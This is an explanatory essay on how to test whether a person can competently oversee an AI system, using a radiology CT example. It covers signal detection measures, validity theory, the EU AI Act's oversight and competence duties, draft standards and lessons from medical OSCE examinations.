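# Measuring whether a person can competently oversee an AI system

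## What an overseer has to do, and what makes a test of it valid

An overseer of an AI system is a person who watches what the system produces and steps in when it goes wrong. Lawmakers and companies rely on human oversight as a safeguard in medicine, hiring, air traffic control and other fields where a mistake can hurt someone, and Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. Oversight competence is the ability to accept what the AI gets right, and to catch and deal with what it gets wrong, in a stated job. Measuring whether a particular person has this ability is similar to finding out whether someone who has passed the written exams can safely treat a patient, a problem medical schools and licensing bodies have worked on for decades.

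*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight as a loop, using a case like the following. A radiologist reads emergency head CT scans with an AI tool that highlights regions of suspected fresh bleeding and gives a probability that there is a bleed. She monitors the tool by looking at the scan, the highlighted region and the score. Sometimes she detects a fault, such as a harmless calcium deposit marked as blood. She then judges whether the fault puts the patient at risk, decides whether to override the tool and, if so, intervenes by changing the report.

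If she has seen the same mistake four times that week, she should also escalate it. In Gaube and colleagues' example, a clinical safety officer looks for patterns across many patients, a governance committee can limit the tool to certain patient groups, and the clinical lead can suspend it. The tool is presumably right on most scans, and then her task is to leave its output alone. This part of the job is easy to forget because it involves no visible action. Gaube and colleagues place it in the most demanding form of oversight, which they call synergy, in which the person overrides wrong outputs and trusts sound ones well enough that person and AI together do better than either alone.

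A person can manage some of these steps and fail at another. One radiologist never notices a calcium deposit, while another notices it but doubts herself and signs a report that leaves it out. The final reports look the same, so a tester who keeps only those cannot tell whether a radiologist missed the deposit or lacked the confidence to report it.

### The person and the arrangement

Definitions of *effective* oversight are about results. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), the privacy authority for EU institutions, considers oversight effective when human involvement tangibly improves outcomes, for instance by preventing harm. Gaube and colleagues likewise judge it by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. These results depend on much more than the overseer, so a hospital can employ an excellent overseer and still have poor oversight.

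In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) name four conditions that an overseer has to meet. She needs causal power, meaning that she can change what the system does or what follows from it. She needs epistemic access, meaning that she knows enough about the situation to see the risk and what would avert it. She also needs self-control, so that she can carry out what she decides, and fitting intentions, meaning that she wants to reduce the risk. Several of these conditions depend largely on the employer. An overseer lacks causal power if the machine's stop button is broken. In an example from the paper, self-control fails because watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander.

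An overseer's knowledge of the situation depends partly on the display. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* reports two online experiments in which people checked information that an AI had extracted. The first experiment varied what participants learned before the task, and the second varied how the display presented the information during it. Both changes significantly affected how well people detected errors.

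A person's score with one interface is weak evidence of how they would perform with another. A tester who wants to compare people has to give all of them the same display, time per case and power to override, and these should match what they will have at work. Inferring competence from results at work also needs care. If a ward's AI errors keep reaching patients, the overseer may be incompetent, or she may have too little time to catch them, such as forty seconds per scan.

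### Counting an overseer's mistakes

The best-known way for an overseer to fail is automation bias, which means following an automated system's wrong advice or missing a problem because the system did not flag it. Sterz and colleagues quote the classic account, in which people use the machine's output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Psychologists divide the resulting mistakes into errors of commission and errors of omission. A radiologist makes an error of commission by reporting a bleed that the tool marked but that is not there, and an error of omission by overlooking a real bleed because the tool marked nothing on the scan.

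If the radiologist and the AI are both wrong, that doesn't prove automation bias, because some bleeds are hard to see and she might have missed this one without the AI. To attribute the mistake to the AI's influence, a tester needs an unaided baseline, which is the radiologist's performance on the same or matched scans without the AI. Sterz and colleagues also point to the opposite failure, in which people trust the system too little, or themselves too much, and override accurate output.

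*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) brings both failures under signal detection theory, a framework for studying decisions made on noisy evidence. The "signal" here is a wrong AI output. Rejecting a wrong output is a hit, accepting one is a miss, and rejecting a correct output is a false alarm. Accepting a correct output is called a "correct rejection", even though the overseer rejects nothing. Errors of omission and commission both count as misses, because in both the overseer lets a wrong output stand. To find out which of the two a person is prone to, a tester must plant both kinds of error in the AI's output and count them separately.

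Sensitivity, in the medical sense, is the share of wrong outputs that the person rejects. Specificity is the share of correct outputs that the person leaves alone, and the false-alarm rate is whatever remains of 100%. The theory adds a model of how these figures come about. Each output gives the overseer some impression of how likely it is to be wrong. Wrong outputs give a stronger impression on average than correct ones, but the two ranges overlap, so some wrong outputs look fine and some correct ones look suspicious. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is *d′* ("d-prime"). It is zero for a person who cannot tell wrong from right at all. The criterion, *c*, marks how strong the impression must be before the person rejects. Langer and colleagues call the first quantity sensitivity and the second response bias, so it helps to keep "sensitivity" for the plain percentage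 and to use *d′* for the distance. The formulas are short:

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)]

The function *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The value of *c* is negative for a person who rejects readily and positive for one who needs a lot of convincing to reject.

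Suppose two radiologists, Ames and Boyd, review the same 200 AI readings, 40 of which are wrong. Each reading is either "bleed" or "no bleed", so rejecting a reading means entering the opposite one.

| | Ames | Boyd |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong readings rejected (hits), of 40 | 32 | 32 |
| Wrong readings accepted (misses) | 8 | 8 |
| Correct readings rejected (false alarms), of 160 | 16 | 64 |
| Correct readings accepted | 144 | 96 |
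| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% |
| Specificity | 90% | 60% |
| *d′* | 2.12 | 1.09 |
| *c* | 0.22 | −0.29 |
| Wrong readings after review | 24 | 72 |

Ames and Boyd caught the same number of errors, but Boyd overturned four times as many correct readings. A tester who counted only caught errors would miss this difference and rank them equal. Without an overseer, 40 of the 200 readings would have been wrong. Ames's review reduced that number by 16, while Boyd's increased it by 32.

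Boyd is more cautious than Ames, as his lower criterion shows, but he is also worse at telling wrong readings from right ones. With Boyd's rate of false alarms, Ames would catch about 39 of the 40 errors, as her *d′* implies, while Boyd would catch about 17 with hers. He catches 32 only because he rejects so many readings. Boyd therefore needs practice at recognising the tool's mistakes, whereas a colleague with Ames's *d′* and a badly placed criterion might only need to be told how often the tool is wrong.

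The best criterion depends on how accurate the AI is compared with the person. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies the same theory to people who take advice from an AI, but with the sign reversed, so a negative value means a readiness to accept the advice. In that model, a neutral bias is best when the person and the AI are about equally accurate. A bias toward accepting advice helps when the AI is more accurate, but can do harm when the person is more accurate.

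Oversight helps much less when AI errors are rare. Suppose the tool is wrong on 1% of 10,000 scans and Ames keeps the criterion she had in the test. She would catch 80 of the 100 errors but overturn 990 correct readings. Even with the criterion that minimizes total mistakes, a person with her *d′* would catch only 13 or 14 of the errors and raise about six false alarms, so the number of wrong readings would fall from 100 to about 93. This calculation treats a false alarm as being as bad as a miss, which few hospitals would accept for brain bleeds. It also assumes that rejecting a reading means flipping the answer, when in practice it may mean asking a colleague to look. Still, a test in which one reading in five is wrong gives the tester enough errors to count, but it may put people in a frame of mind that they will not have on the ward.

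The formulas assume two bell curves of equal width, and they break down for anyone who catches every error or raises no false alarms, because *z* has no finite value at 100% or 0%. A common correction for a perfect score is to subtract half a case, turning 40 out of 40 into 39.5 out of 40. This is harmless with 40 planted errors, but with five it turns a perfect score into 90%, and the person's *d′* then depends as much on the correction as on their performance. Sensitivity and specificity require no model of how the overseer makes decisions, and testers should publish both together, whatever else they calculate.

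### From knowing to doing

Ames and Boyd got their scores by doing the task. A quiz would have been far cheaper. Medical teachers have a standard vocabulary for the difference, which they owe to George Miller. The pyramid in Miller (1990), *The assessment of clinical skills/competence/performance*, has four levels: "knows" at the base, then "knows how", "shows how" and, at the top, "does". Norcini (2003), in *Work based assessment*, glosses them as knowledge, competence, performance and action, and separates the top level from the rest because it concerns what happens in practice and not in an artificial testing situation. ("Competence" in that gloss is narrower than in ordinary speech, where it covers most of the pyramid.)

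A multiple-choice question about automation bias, or about what the tool's probability score means, tests "knows". A written case, in which the radiologist is given symptoms and a score and has to say what should be done next, tests the level above. The 200-reading session with planted errors is a simulation, so it tests "shows how". To test "does", a hospital would have to observe her normal work, either by checking her past decisions against what was later learned about the patients or by planting errors in her ordinary queue.

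According to *Amending Miller's Pyramid to Include Professional Identity Formation* (2016), Miller thought that no single method could cover the complexity of medical practice and that each level of his pyramid needed its own methods. He was enthusiastic about simulation. Workplace assessment was still largely unexplored when he wrote, according to *Entrustment Decision Making* (2021), but procedures and instruments developed in the three decades since have filled much of the gap. *Assessment of professional competence*, which reviews methods from the bottom of the pyramid to the top, treats those for the lower three levels as nearly established technology and places current development at the top level.

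A hospital still has reason to test people at the lower levels rather than only watch them work, because at work nobody has a list of the correct answers. When a radiologist accepts a wrong reading and no one looks at the scan again, the miss goes undetected, at least until the patient gets worse. Real AI errors may also be so rare that she sees ten in a year and her colleague sees ten different ones. With planted errors, the tester knows the correct answers, controls how many errors each person sees and can give everyone the same cases. However, if the session is open, the radiologist knows she is being tested.

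Knowledge tests are still useful in this scheme. A radiologist who misunderstands the probability score will probably misuse it, and a quiz would quickly reveal the misunderstanding. The problem is using a pass on that quiz as evidence for a claim two levels higher.

### What a score can support

That last mistake is one of validity. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, argues that validity is a property of what scores are taken to mean and the actions people base on them, not of the test itself. Ames's result may well support the claim that she can tell this tool's errors from its correct readings on emergency head scans, but it does very little to support the claim that she is fit to oversee medical AI. Messick applies the principle to work samples and realistic simulations as much as to written tests, so resembling the job does not by itself make a test valid.

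He names two threats to validity and thinks both are present in every assessment. The first is construct underrepresentation, which means that the test leaves out part of the construct, the thing it is supposed to measure. If every reading in the session were wrong, someone who rejected everything would get full marks, and the test would not measure whether they leave correct output alone, which is half of an overseer's competence. Dropping the escalation step would be a milder case of the same fault.

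The second threat, construct-irrelevant variance, arises when scores also reflect something the test is not meant to measure. A radiologist who has never used the testing software may score too low because she struggles with the menus. Scores come out too high when the material contains clues unrelated to the skill, such as artificial bleeds with suspiciously sharp edges or a planted error in every fifth case. Messick thinks elaborate "authentic" simulations are especially prone to this problem, because people use contextual clues to navigate complex situations, and some of those clues may exist only in the simulation.

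He admits that what counts as irrelevant is contentious. A superb radiologist could score highly on a test of oversight by ignoring the AI, reading every scan herself and catching most of its mistakes. If the tester wants to claim that she will stop wrong readings from reaching patients, her skill with scans is part of what the test should measure. But that skill distorts the score if the claim is that the AI does not sway her judgement, and the tester then needs her unaided baseline to correct for it. The two claims require different tests, or at least different calculations from the same test.

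Messick described what can threaten a test's validity. Michael Kane, another measurement theorist, wanted a procedure for validating a test. In *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, Kane (1990) complains that the literature offered plenty of advice on how to collect each kind of evidence but little on which kind to collect, so testers were tempted to gather whatever was easiest. His remedy is to write down the whole chain of reasoning from a score to the conclusion or decision that someone wants to base on it, which he calls the interpretive argument. The tester then looks for evidence on its most doubtful steps, and the case built from that evidence is the validity argument.

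Medical educators have taken up this approach. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments* (2015) presents it as a series of inferences from a single observation to a final decision, and *Establishing the Validity of Licensing Examination Scores* sorts the evidence under four headings: scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision. Good evidence under one heading does not make up for a lack of evidence under another, so a test of an overseer can fail at any of the four.

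Scoring turns what the person did into a mark. According to *Validation of educational assessments*, this rests on the assumption that the score captures the key aspects of the performance. If the tool misses a bleed on the right side of the brain, and Boyd rejects its reading because he believes he sees one on the left, the marking sheet shows a hit even though he has not found the fault. In other fields, people may disagree about the answer key itself. Langer and colleagues count unfair outputs among the errors an overseer should detect, and they note that somebody must first choose a standard of fairness. If two testers choose different standards, one could mark a rejection as a hit and the other could mark the same rejection as a false alarm.

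Generalisation is the inference from a person's score on these tasks to the score they could expect on other tasks of the same kind. If all 40 wrong readings involve small bleeds near the skull, Ames's 80% applies only to bleeds of that kind. *Assessment of professional competence* lists the finding that competence is specific rather than generic among the best documented in its field, which is why the number of tasks matters so much in any performance examination. Generalisation also depends on reliability, which is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people and would recur on a repeat of the test. With a reliability of 0.8, four fifths of the variation is of that kind and the rest is noise from the choice of cases, the examiner or the day. A highly reliable test can still measure the wrong thing, since speed with a mouse can vary between people just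 as consistently as skill with scans.

Extrapolation is the step from how someone performs on the test to how they will perform on the job. Ames was rested when she took her one-hour test, and she knew that some of the readings were wrong. At four in the morning, after sixty correct readings in a row, she may look at the next one quite differently. Making the test more realistic helps, but it supports the extrapolation only by making the test resemble the job. Direct evidence would come from comparing people's test results with the errors the same people catch at work, which requires measuring their work.

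The decision is the step from a score to a consequence, usually through a cut score, the mark at or above which a person passes. A hospital that set its cut score at 75% of errors caught, and looked at nothing else, would pass Boyd, whose reviews leave patients worse off than the tool alone. Kane warns in a later paper (2013) that evidence for an interpretation of a score does not by itself justify a use of it, and that bad consequences can make a use unacceptable. If the hospital's radiologists learn that they lose marks only for missed errors, the sensible way for them to prepare is to reject more readings, and pass rates will rise while the reports that reach the wards get worse.

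## The EU AI Act: a duty of competence without a test

Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa require human involvement in some decisions made with AI, but the European Union's AI Act has more specific requirements, as Langer, Lazar and Baum note in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025). Its oversight rules cover "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine. The Act divides the duties between the provider, which puts the system on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. For the tool that looks for bleeds on head CT scans, the manufacturer is the provider and the hospital is the deployer.

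Most of the detail is in Article 14, which concerns the provider. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must supply the system in such a way that its overseers are "enabled, as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- (a) understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance
- (b) remain aware of their own possible automation bias
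- (c) interpret the output correctly
- (d) decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- (e) intervene in its operation, or bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar

A manufacturer could meet all five with a good display and a clear manual, even if the hospital gave the tool to somebody who ignored both. Paragraph 2 of the European Commission's *Article 26* addresses the person, obliging the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The article sets no level of competence and no way of checking it, and paragraph 3 leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources and activities.

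Incentives are also missing from that list. The legal scholar Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), argues that overseers may lack competence or have harmful incentives, and that institutions should be designed to account for overseers' fallibility. Harmful incentives are harder to test for than incompetence. A radiologist whose department pays her per scan may catch every planted error in a test, where she loses nothing by being careful, and then accept the AI's readings at work without checking them. Gaube and colleagues, in a framework from a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, give the similar example of productivity targets that reward rapid acceptance of AI output.

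### What changed in 2026

Article 4, on AI literacy, is the duty that comes closest to an obligation to educate everyone. The original *EU AI Act* required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced this wording on 27 July 2026. Companies must now take measures to "support the development" of AI literacy, and a new sentence clarifies that they need not guarantee any specific level in any individual. The lawmakers' stated reasons were that a strict obligation did not suit every kind of company and put an extra burden on smaller ones.

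A company can therefore comply with Article 4 by offering a suitable course, regardless of what each employee learns. However, the omnibus did not change Article 26(2), so a deployer still needs overseers who have the necessary competence. Any legal basis for testing individuals would have to come from that article.

Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 applies yet. For the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring, the omnibus delayed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, the delay is from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The CT tool, as a medical device, would normally fall in the second group. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private clinic that keeps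 an unchanged older tool might therefore never come under Article 26. The European Union also gave the Commission power to limit Article 14, but not Article 26, for products whose own safety laws protect people equally well.

### What each duty would look like in practice

Understanding a system's limits, as in point (a), should change how a person treats particular cases. If the manual warns that the CT tool does badly on scans blurred by movement, a radiologist who has understood this will check blurred scans more carefully than sharp ones. A tester can check for this by planting errors in the tool's results for both kinds of scan. The duty also covers *unexpected* performance, so some planted errors should be of a kind the manual does not mention. The test could also make the tool gradually worse over several hundred readings, to see whether the radiologist notices the trend and reports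 it.

A written test covers point (c), on interpreting the output, best. A tester can show the radiologist a bleed probability of 30% and ask what it means and what she would do next. If she treats everything below 50% as a clean scan, a few such questions will reveal the mistake.

For point (d), she has to override wrong readings and leave correct ones alone, which the counts of hits and false alarms already measure. Testing whether she can decide not to use the system at all requires a different task. If the manufacturer designed the tool for adults, the tester could include a child's scan that the tool happens to read correctly. A competent overseer would set the tool's answer aside and read the scan herself, but a marking sheet that recorded only the final diagnosis would not show that she had done so.

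Point (e), stopping the system, calls for a drill in which the tester measures how long the overseer takes to halt it and whether she leaves it in a safe state. Stopping an automated insulin pump is easier than keeping the patient safe afterwards, because the patient still needs insulin and somebody has to know how to provide it.

Article 14(5) adds a rule for remote biometric identification, in which a system picks a person out of a database, for instance by their face. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. National or EU law can waive the second verification as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum. If each person wrongly confirms one false match in five, both will confirm only one in 25 if their mistakes are independent, but close to one in five if the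 same resemblance fools them both. A tester therefore has to score the pair as well as each member, and make sure that neither sees the other's answer first. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring case, they found that having two designated overseers risked diffusing responsibility between them.

### Being aware of a bias and resisting it

Point (b) is the hardest to turn into behaviour because a person can be aware of automation bias without resisting it. A radiologist can define the bias, believe that it affects her, and still accept a wrong reading from the tool. In a randomised trial, doctors trained in AI literacy still followed a language model's wrong advice. Conversely, a radiologist who has never heard the term may resist the bias well because she always reads the scan before looking at the tool.

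Taken literally, point (b) covers only awareness, and a manufacturer could arguably satisfy it with a warning on the login screen. But under Article 14(2), oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks, and awareness that changes nobody's decisions reduces no risk. On that reading, a tester should measure resistance, which requires the unaided baseline. Ames rejected 32 of the tool's 40 wrong readings. If she gets 37 of 40 matched scans right without the tool, the difference of five is a rough estimate of how many scans she misdiagnosed because of it.

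An assessor can also measure awareness by asking Ames afterwards how many wrong readings she thinks she accepted because of the tool. If she answers "none", she is unaware of her own tendency, however well she can explain other people's. If she answers "about five", she is aware of it but has not overcome it.

The word "remain" in point (b) also matters because, as Gaube and colleagues point out, people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring. Awareness on the day of the training course is therefore weak evidence of awareness at the end of a night shift. A test of point (b) would have to last long enough for attention to fade.

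### The standards

Technical standards could supply the detail that the Act lacks. Once the EU has published the reference for a harmonised European standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. These standards are late, which is one reason lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules.

The draft on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, appeared on 7 August 2026, and the German standards institute DIN took public comments on it until 7 October. The contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) includes a clause called "Testing for automation bias", next to one on awareness of that bias. Both clauses and the start of the next fit on a single page, which leaves little room for a test procedure. The heading could refer to testing individual overseers, or to testing whether the product's interface misleads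 a sample of users. The second seems more likely, since DIN says the standard is primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. Another clause sets competency requirements for the people who review biometric matches, but it may not specify how to test for that competency.

The draft oversight standard may be published with few changes. In October 2025 the European standards bodies decided to speed up their work on AI standards. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a draft with a positive result in the public enquiry can skip the formal vote. Comments made during the enquiry are then left for the next version. If this applies to the oversight standard, an objection that the testing clause is too vague would not change the first edition.

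The international counterpart, ISO/IEC 42105, was also a draft when its public enquiry closed on 16 February 2026. The scope of ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) covers human control and monitoring of AI in all types of organisation. As its title indicates, it offers guidance, so any test in it would only be a recommendation. The Commission also has to write guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26, and could describe a test of overseers there.

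### Checklists and empirical tests

Whoever fills in the detail will have to choose among assessment methods that Langer, Lazar and Baum place on a continuum. At one end, an auditor works through a checklist. Their sample items include whether the overseer "has been made aware" of the tendency to overtrust AI, whether she has had adequate training, and whether there is a stop button. At the other end, overseers monitor the system for a set time while researchers record whether they detect wrong outputs, intervene when necessary and override accurately.

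The first sample item shows how a checklist can weaken a duty. It changes the Act's "remain aware" to "has been made aware", which a signed attendance sheet is enough to prove. Langer, Lazar and Baum also think an exhaustive list would be hard to write, because each item can be broken down into more specific ones, such as the skills an overseer needs or the longest shift she may work. Without concrete standards, a company can justify almost any arrangement afterwards as the best possible one.

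Empirical tests have problems too, starting with the time and expertise they require. Suppose a recruitment firm tests an overseer on 20 planted errors, with one output in five wrong. She has to review 100 cases, which takes five hours at three minutes each, and someone with expertise in such studies has to prepare the cases and analyse the results. If she catches 16 of the 20 errors, her score is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%, so the firm still cannot tell whether she is mediocre or excellent. Langer, Lazar and Baum add that results may not transfer to another context, and that it is unclear whether a firm should test again after every software update or change of staff. An update can give a tool new weaknesses, so a pass on the old version may mean little even if it is still officially valid.

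Fairness is difficult for a different reason, which is that people may not agree on the right answer. Suppose two groups of 100 people apply for a job, 60 in the first group and 30 in the second are qualified, and a hiring tool shortlists exactly the qualified ones. The tool is fair by a standard that compares error rates, because it makes no errors, but unfair by one that requires shortlisting an equal share of each group. An overseer who sees one application at a time could not detect the disparity, because no single decision looks wrong. Gaube and colleagues assign this kind of monitoring to a "systemic" layer of oversight, in which people examine many decisions together. A tester can avoid part of the problem by telling overseers which standard to apply, or by planting cases that nearly everyone would call unfair, such as identical CVs that get different scores under different names.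 The test then covers only the part of fairness on which people already agree.

Given these difficulties, checklists deserve more credit than researchers usually give them. Most companies in the EU are small, and a firm with no compliance department needs to know what it has to do. Langer, Lazar and Baum warn that uncertainty could discourage such firms from using AI at all. A checklist also works better than a test for some conditions of good oversight, such as written authority to override or enough time per case, because testing the overseer would not reveal them. Even a basic checklist would improve on current practice if the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, is right that teams point to an organisational chart and assume it satisfies Article 26(2).

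The template in Gaube and colleagues' framework is a more thorough instrument of this kind. For each layer of oversight, a company writes down the overseers' competencies, authority, responsibilities and intentions, and how they monitor, assess risk, decide and intervene. Gaube and colleagues tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnostics, and found that it revealed dependencies and risks that people might otherwise have overlooked. But a hospital can list "can recognise false positives" as a competency its overseer needs without showing that the overseer has it.

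Failing an item on a checklist is strong evidence that something is wrong, but passing every item is only weak evidence that the overseer is competent. Boyd could have the training certificate, the authority and the stop button, and his reviews would still do more harm than good. Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest adding an empirical test if the checklist gives unclear results, but Boyd would clearly pass the checklist and so would not be tested. It would make more sense to require the test wherever a missed error could do serious harm. Article 14(3) offers some support for this, since it requires oversight measures to be commensurate with the risks.

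Small firms could also share the cost of testing. The non-binding guide to human oversight from AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, proposes that providers build in a "forced error" mode, which makes the system deliberately produce some wrong outputs. The deployer then analyses how people respond, both before the system goes live and as part of training. In one example, the system proposes an unsuitable insulin dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor has to spot the problem, mark the dose as wrong and enter the right one. The provider builds the mode once, and every hospital that buys the system can use it. The guide also recommends paying special attention to training and evaluation when a new version arrives, which at least partly answers the question of when to retest.

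AESIA restricts the mode to test environments because an error planted in live use could lead to a real one. The doctor will therefore know that she is not treating a patient. The mode is optional, and the guide specifies neither how many errors to plant nor what counts as a pass. Its examples cover only how the doctor responds to wrong outputs, not whether she leaves correct doses unchanged.

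## The structured clinical examination: what makes a performance task valid

Fifty years ago, medical schools' examinations were a poor guide to which students were competent. For much of the twentieth century, the schools relied on unstructured oral examinations and on the "long case", in which examiners assessed a candidate on a single patient (Rangiah, 2026, *The objective structured clinical examination in family medicine training*). By the early 1970s they were adding a few short cases to cover the specialties that the long case left out. *The objective structured clinical examination (OSCE) the true origins* describes these short cases as largely tests of physical examination, which mostly ignored history taking, the questioning of patients about their symptoms and past illnesses.

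When a candidate examines only one patient, the result depends heavily on which patient they get. One candidate might get a cheerful man with a textbook heart murmur, and the next a confused man with three diseases. Examiners also differed in how strictly they marked, and the PACES examination shows that later reforms reduced this problem but did not remove it. In *Techniques for measuring clinical competence*, Newble considers the traditional examination seriously limited in both validity and reliability.

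In 1975 Ronald Harden, a medical educator in Dundee, and three colleagues published an alternative that became known as the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE). Every candidate rotates through the same series of stations, completing a short task at each. Harden's version had 16 five-minute stations, took 85 minutes, and could accommodate 32 students in a morning.

### Inside one station

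One of Harden's stations worked roughly like this. A written brief told the candidate to take a history from a woman who had come into hospital the day before with sudden breathlessness. The woman was a standardised patient, someone who plays the same patient in the same way for every candidate. Her script described a 23-year-old nurse with asthma since childhood who used an inhaler and smoked 10 to 15 cigarettes a day. The candidate had five minutes to find this out.

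Someone who knows the case scores the candidate on a marking sheet that the examiners agreed on in advance, with items such as whether the candidate asked about smoking. In Harden's version, a doctor could both play the patient and do the scoring. When the time is up, the candidate moves to the next station and answers written questions about what the nurse said. A candidate who forgot to ask about a cough cannot go back, so the questions cannot serve as hints.

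The fixed script and the agreed sheet remove two reasons why equally good candidates might get different marks. The time limit also makes candidates comparable, but five minutes is enough for only part of a history, so a station may favour quick candidates over careful ones. In Messick's terms, that would be construct-irrelevant variance, unless the job also requires speed.

### Why one case is not enough

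Performance on one case is a poor predictor of performance on the next, which medical educators call case specificity. A student who takes an excellent history from the breathless nurse may do badly ten minutes later with a man who has stomach pain, perhaps because she knows more about lungs than bowels or saw an asthma patient that week. Overseers probably show the same pattern, because recognising a calcium deposit that a CT tool has marked as blood takes different knowledge from recognising a false alarm for sepsis.

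The remedy is to use many cases, and the Spearman-Brown formula estimates how much this helps. If one station has a reliability of *r*, then the total score on *k* similar stations has a reliability of

*R* = *k* × *r* / [1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*]

The formula works because the effect of ability adds up across stations while luck partly cancels out. When scores from *k* stations are added together, the variance from real differences between candidates grows with *k*², but the variance from luck grows only with *k*.

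This example assumes a single-station reliability of 0.15, which means that scores on any two stations have a correlation of 0.15. A candidate in the top half at one station then has about a 55% chance of being in the top half at the next. The times below assume ten minutes per station.

| Stations | Reliability of the total (illustrative) | Testing time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 10 minutes |
| 6 | 0.51 | 1 hour |
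| 12 | 0.68 | 2 hours |
| 24 | 0.81 | 4 hours |
| 48 | 0.89 | 8 hours |

The first hour of testing adds far more reliability than the last four hours combined. Examiners who want a reliability of 0.8, a common target when a licence depends on the result, would need 23 stations of this quality.

Real examinations follow the formula fairly closely. *Development and validation of a simulation-based assessment of operative competence* reports a reliability of 0.7 for eight surgical stations and estimates that it would take 14 to exceed 0.8. Spearman-Brown gives 0.80 for 14 stations. The single-station reliability was about 0.23, higher than in the table, but the estimate is rough because only 13 surgeons took the test.

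The best overall figures come from *A Systematic Review of the Reliability of Objective Structured Clinical Examination Scores* (Brannick, Erol-Korkmaz and Prewett, 2011), which pooled 188 estimates from 39 studies. Average reliability across stations was 0.66, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.62 to 0.70. On a scale with a standard deviation of 100 points, the standard error of each candidate's score would be about 58 points, which is large for a candidate near the pass mark. Examinations with more stations, and with more examiners at each, were more reliable than average. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of measurement properties* reports a lower pooled figure of 0.55 for physiotherapy examinations.

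Brannick and colleagues also looked at consistency among the items within a station, which averaged 0.78. Communication skills were more consistent than clinical skills within a station but less consistent across stations. A student may be at ease throughout one conversation and awkward throughout the next, so ten ticks for good communication with the same patient are much weaker evidence of her general communication skill than they appear.

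Ames's 200 CT readings resemble one very long station. Another 200 would make her score with that tool more precise, but would hardly improve the hospital's estimate of how she would oversee a sepsis alarm.

The formula also helps in interpreting published reliability figures. *A brief peer-assessed OSCE for evaluating undergraduate abdominal ultrasound training* reports an internal consistency of 0.73 for practical skills and only 0.34 for interpreting the images, but the examination had 22 practical criteria and four interpretive ones. With only four criteria, the practical figure would also fall to about 0.33. The low figure for interpretation is therefore probably due to having too few items, rather than to interpretation being much harder to measure. A test of overseers could easily have the same fault if it included many items on operating the software and few on judging its output.

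### Checklists and global ratings

Examiners usually score a station with either a checklist or a global rating. On a checklist, they tick off specific actions, such as asking about smoking or listening to the heart with the patient leaning forward. For a global rating, they judge the whole performance on a scale, such as 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent). Checklists look more objective, which is why the reformers of the 1970s recommended them.

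*OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999) compared medical students, trainee doctors and experienced family doctors in interviews with standardised psychiatric patients. The experienced doctors got the best global ratings but the worst checklist scores. A plausible reason is that an expert identifies the problem with a few well-chosen questions and skips the rest, while a novice works through the whole list and gets a tick for each item. The checklist rewarded thoroughness, which experts need less than beginners do.

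In *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training*, 144 course participants received a checklist score, a global rating and a rating on nine competencies. The two ratings correlated at 0.85 with each other, but the checklist correlated with them at only 0.19 and 0.13 and was the least reliable of the three measures. A halo effect, in which an examiner's general impression influences the rating of each competency, may explain some of the correlation between the two ratings.

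Later results are more favourable to checklists. When internal medicine residents in their first four years of training completed 27 stations, only one station had global ratings that rose with experience and checklist scores that did not. How well a checklist works probably depends a lot on what is on it. A list of twenty routine questions will favour the novice, but a list of the four questions that would change the treatment may not.

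A checklist for overseers risks the same problem. Items such as "opened the original scan", "read the probability score" and "checked the patient's age" would favour a radiologist who performs every check on every case over one who goes straight to the region where the tool tends to fail. A tester who plants errors can mark the radiologist's decision directly. A short checklist could then cover steps that can't be judged from the decision, such as whether she reported a recurring fault to the safety officer.

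### Scores and later complaints

Few studies have followed candidates into practice long enough to see whether their scores predicted anything. One of the largest, *Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination as Predictors of Complaints* (Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues, 2007), traced 3,424 doctors who took Canada's 20-case clinical skills examination between 1993 and 1996 and went on to practise in Ontario or Quebec. By 2005, regulators had upheld 696 complaints against them, and about one doctor in six had at least one upheld complaint.

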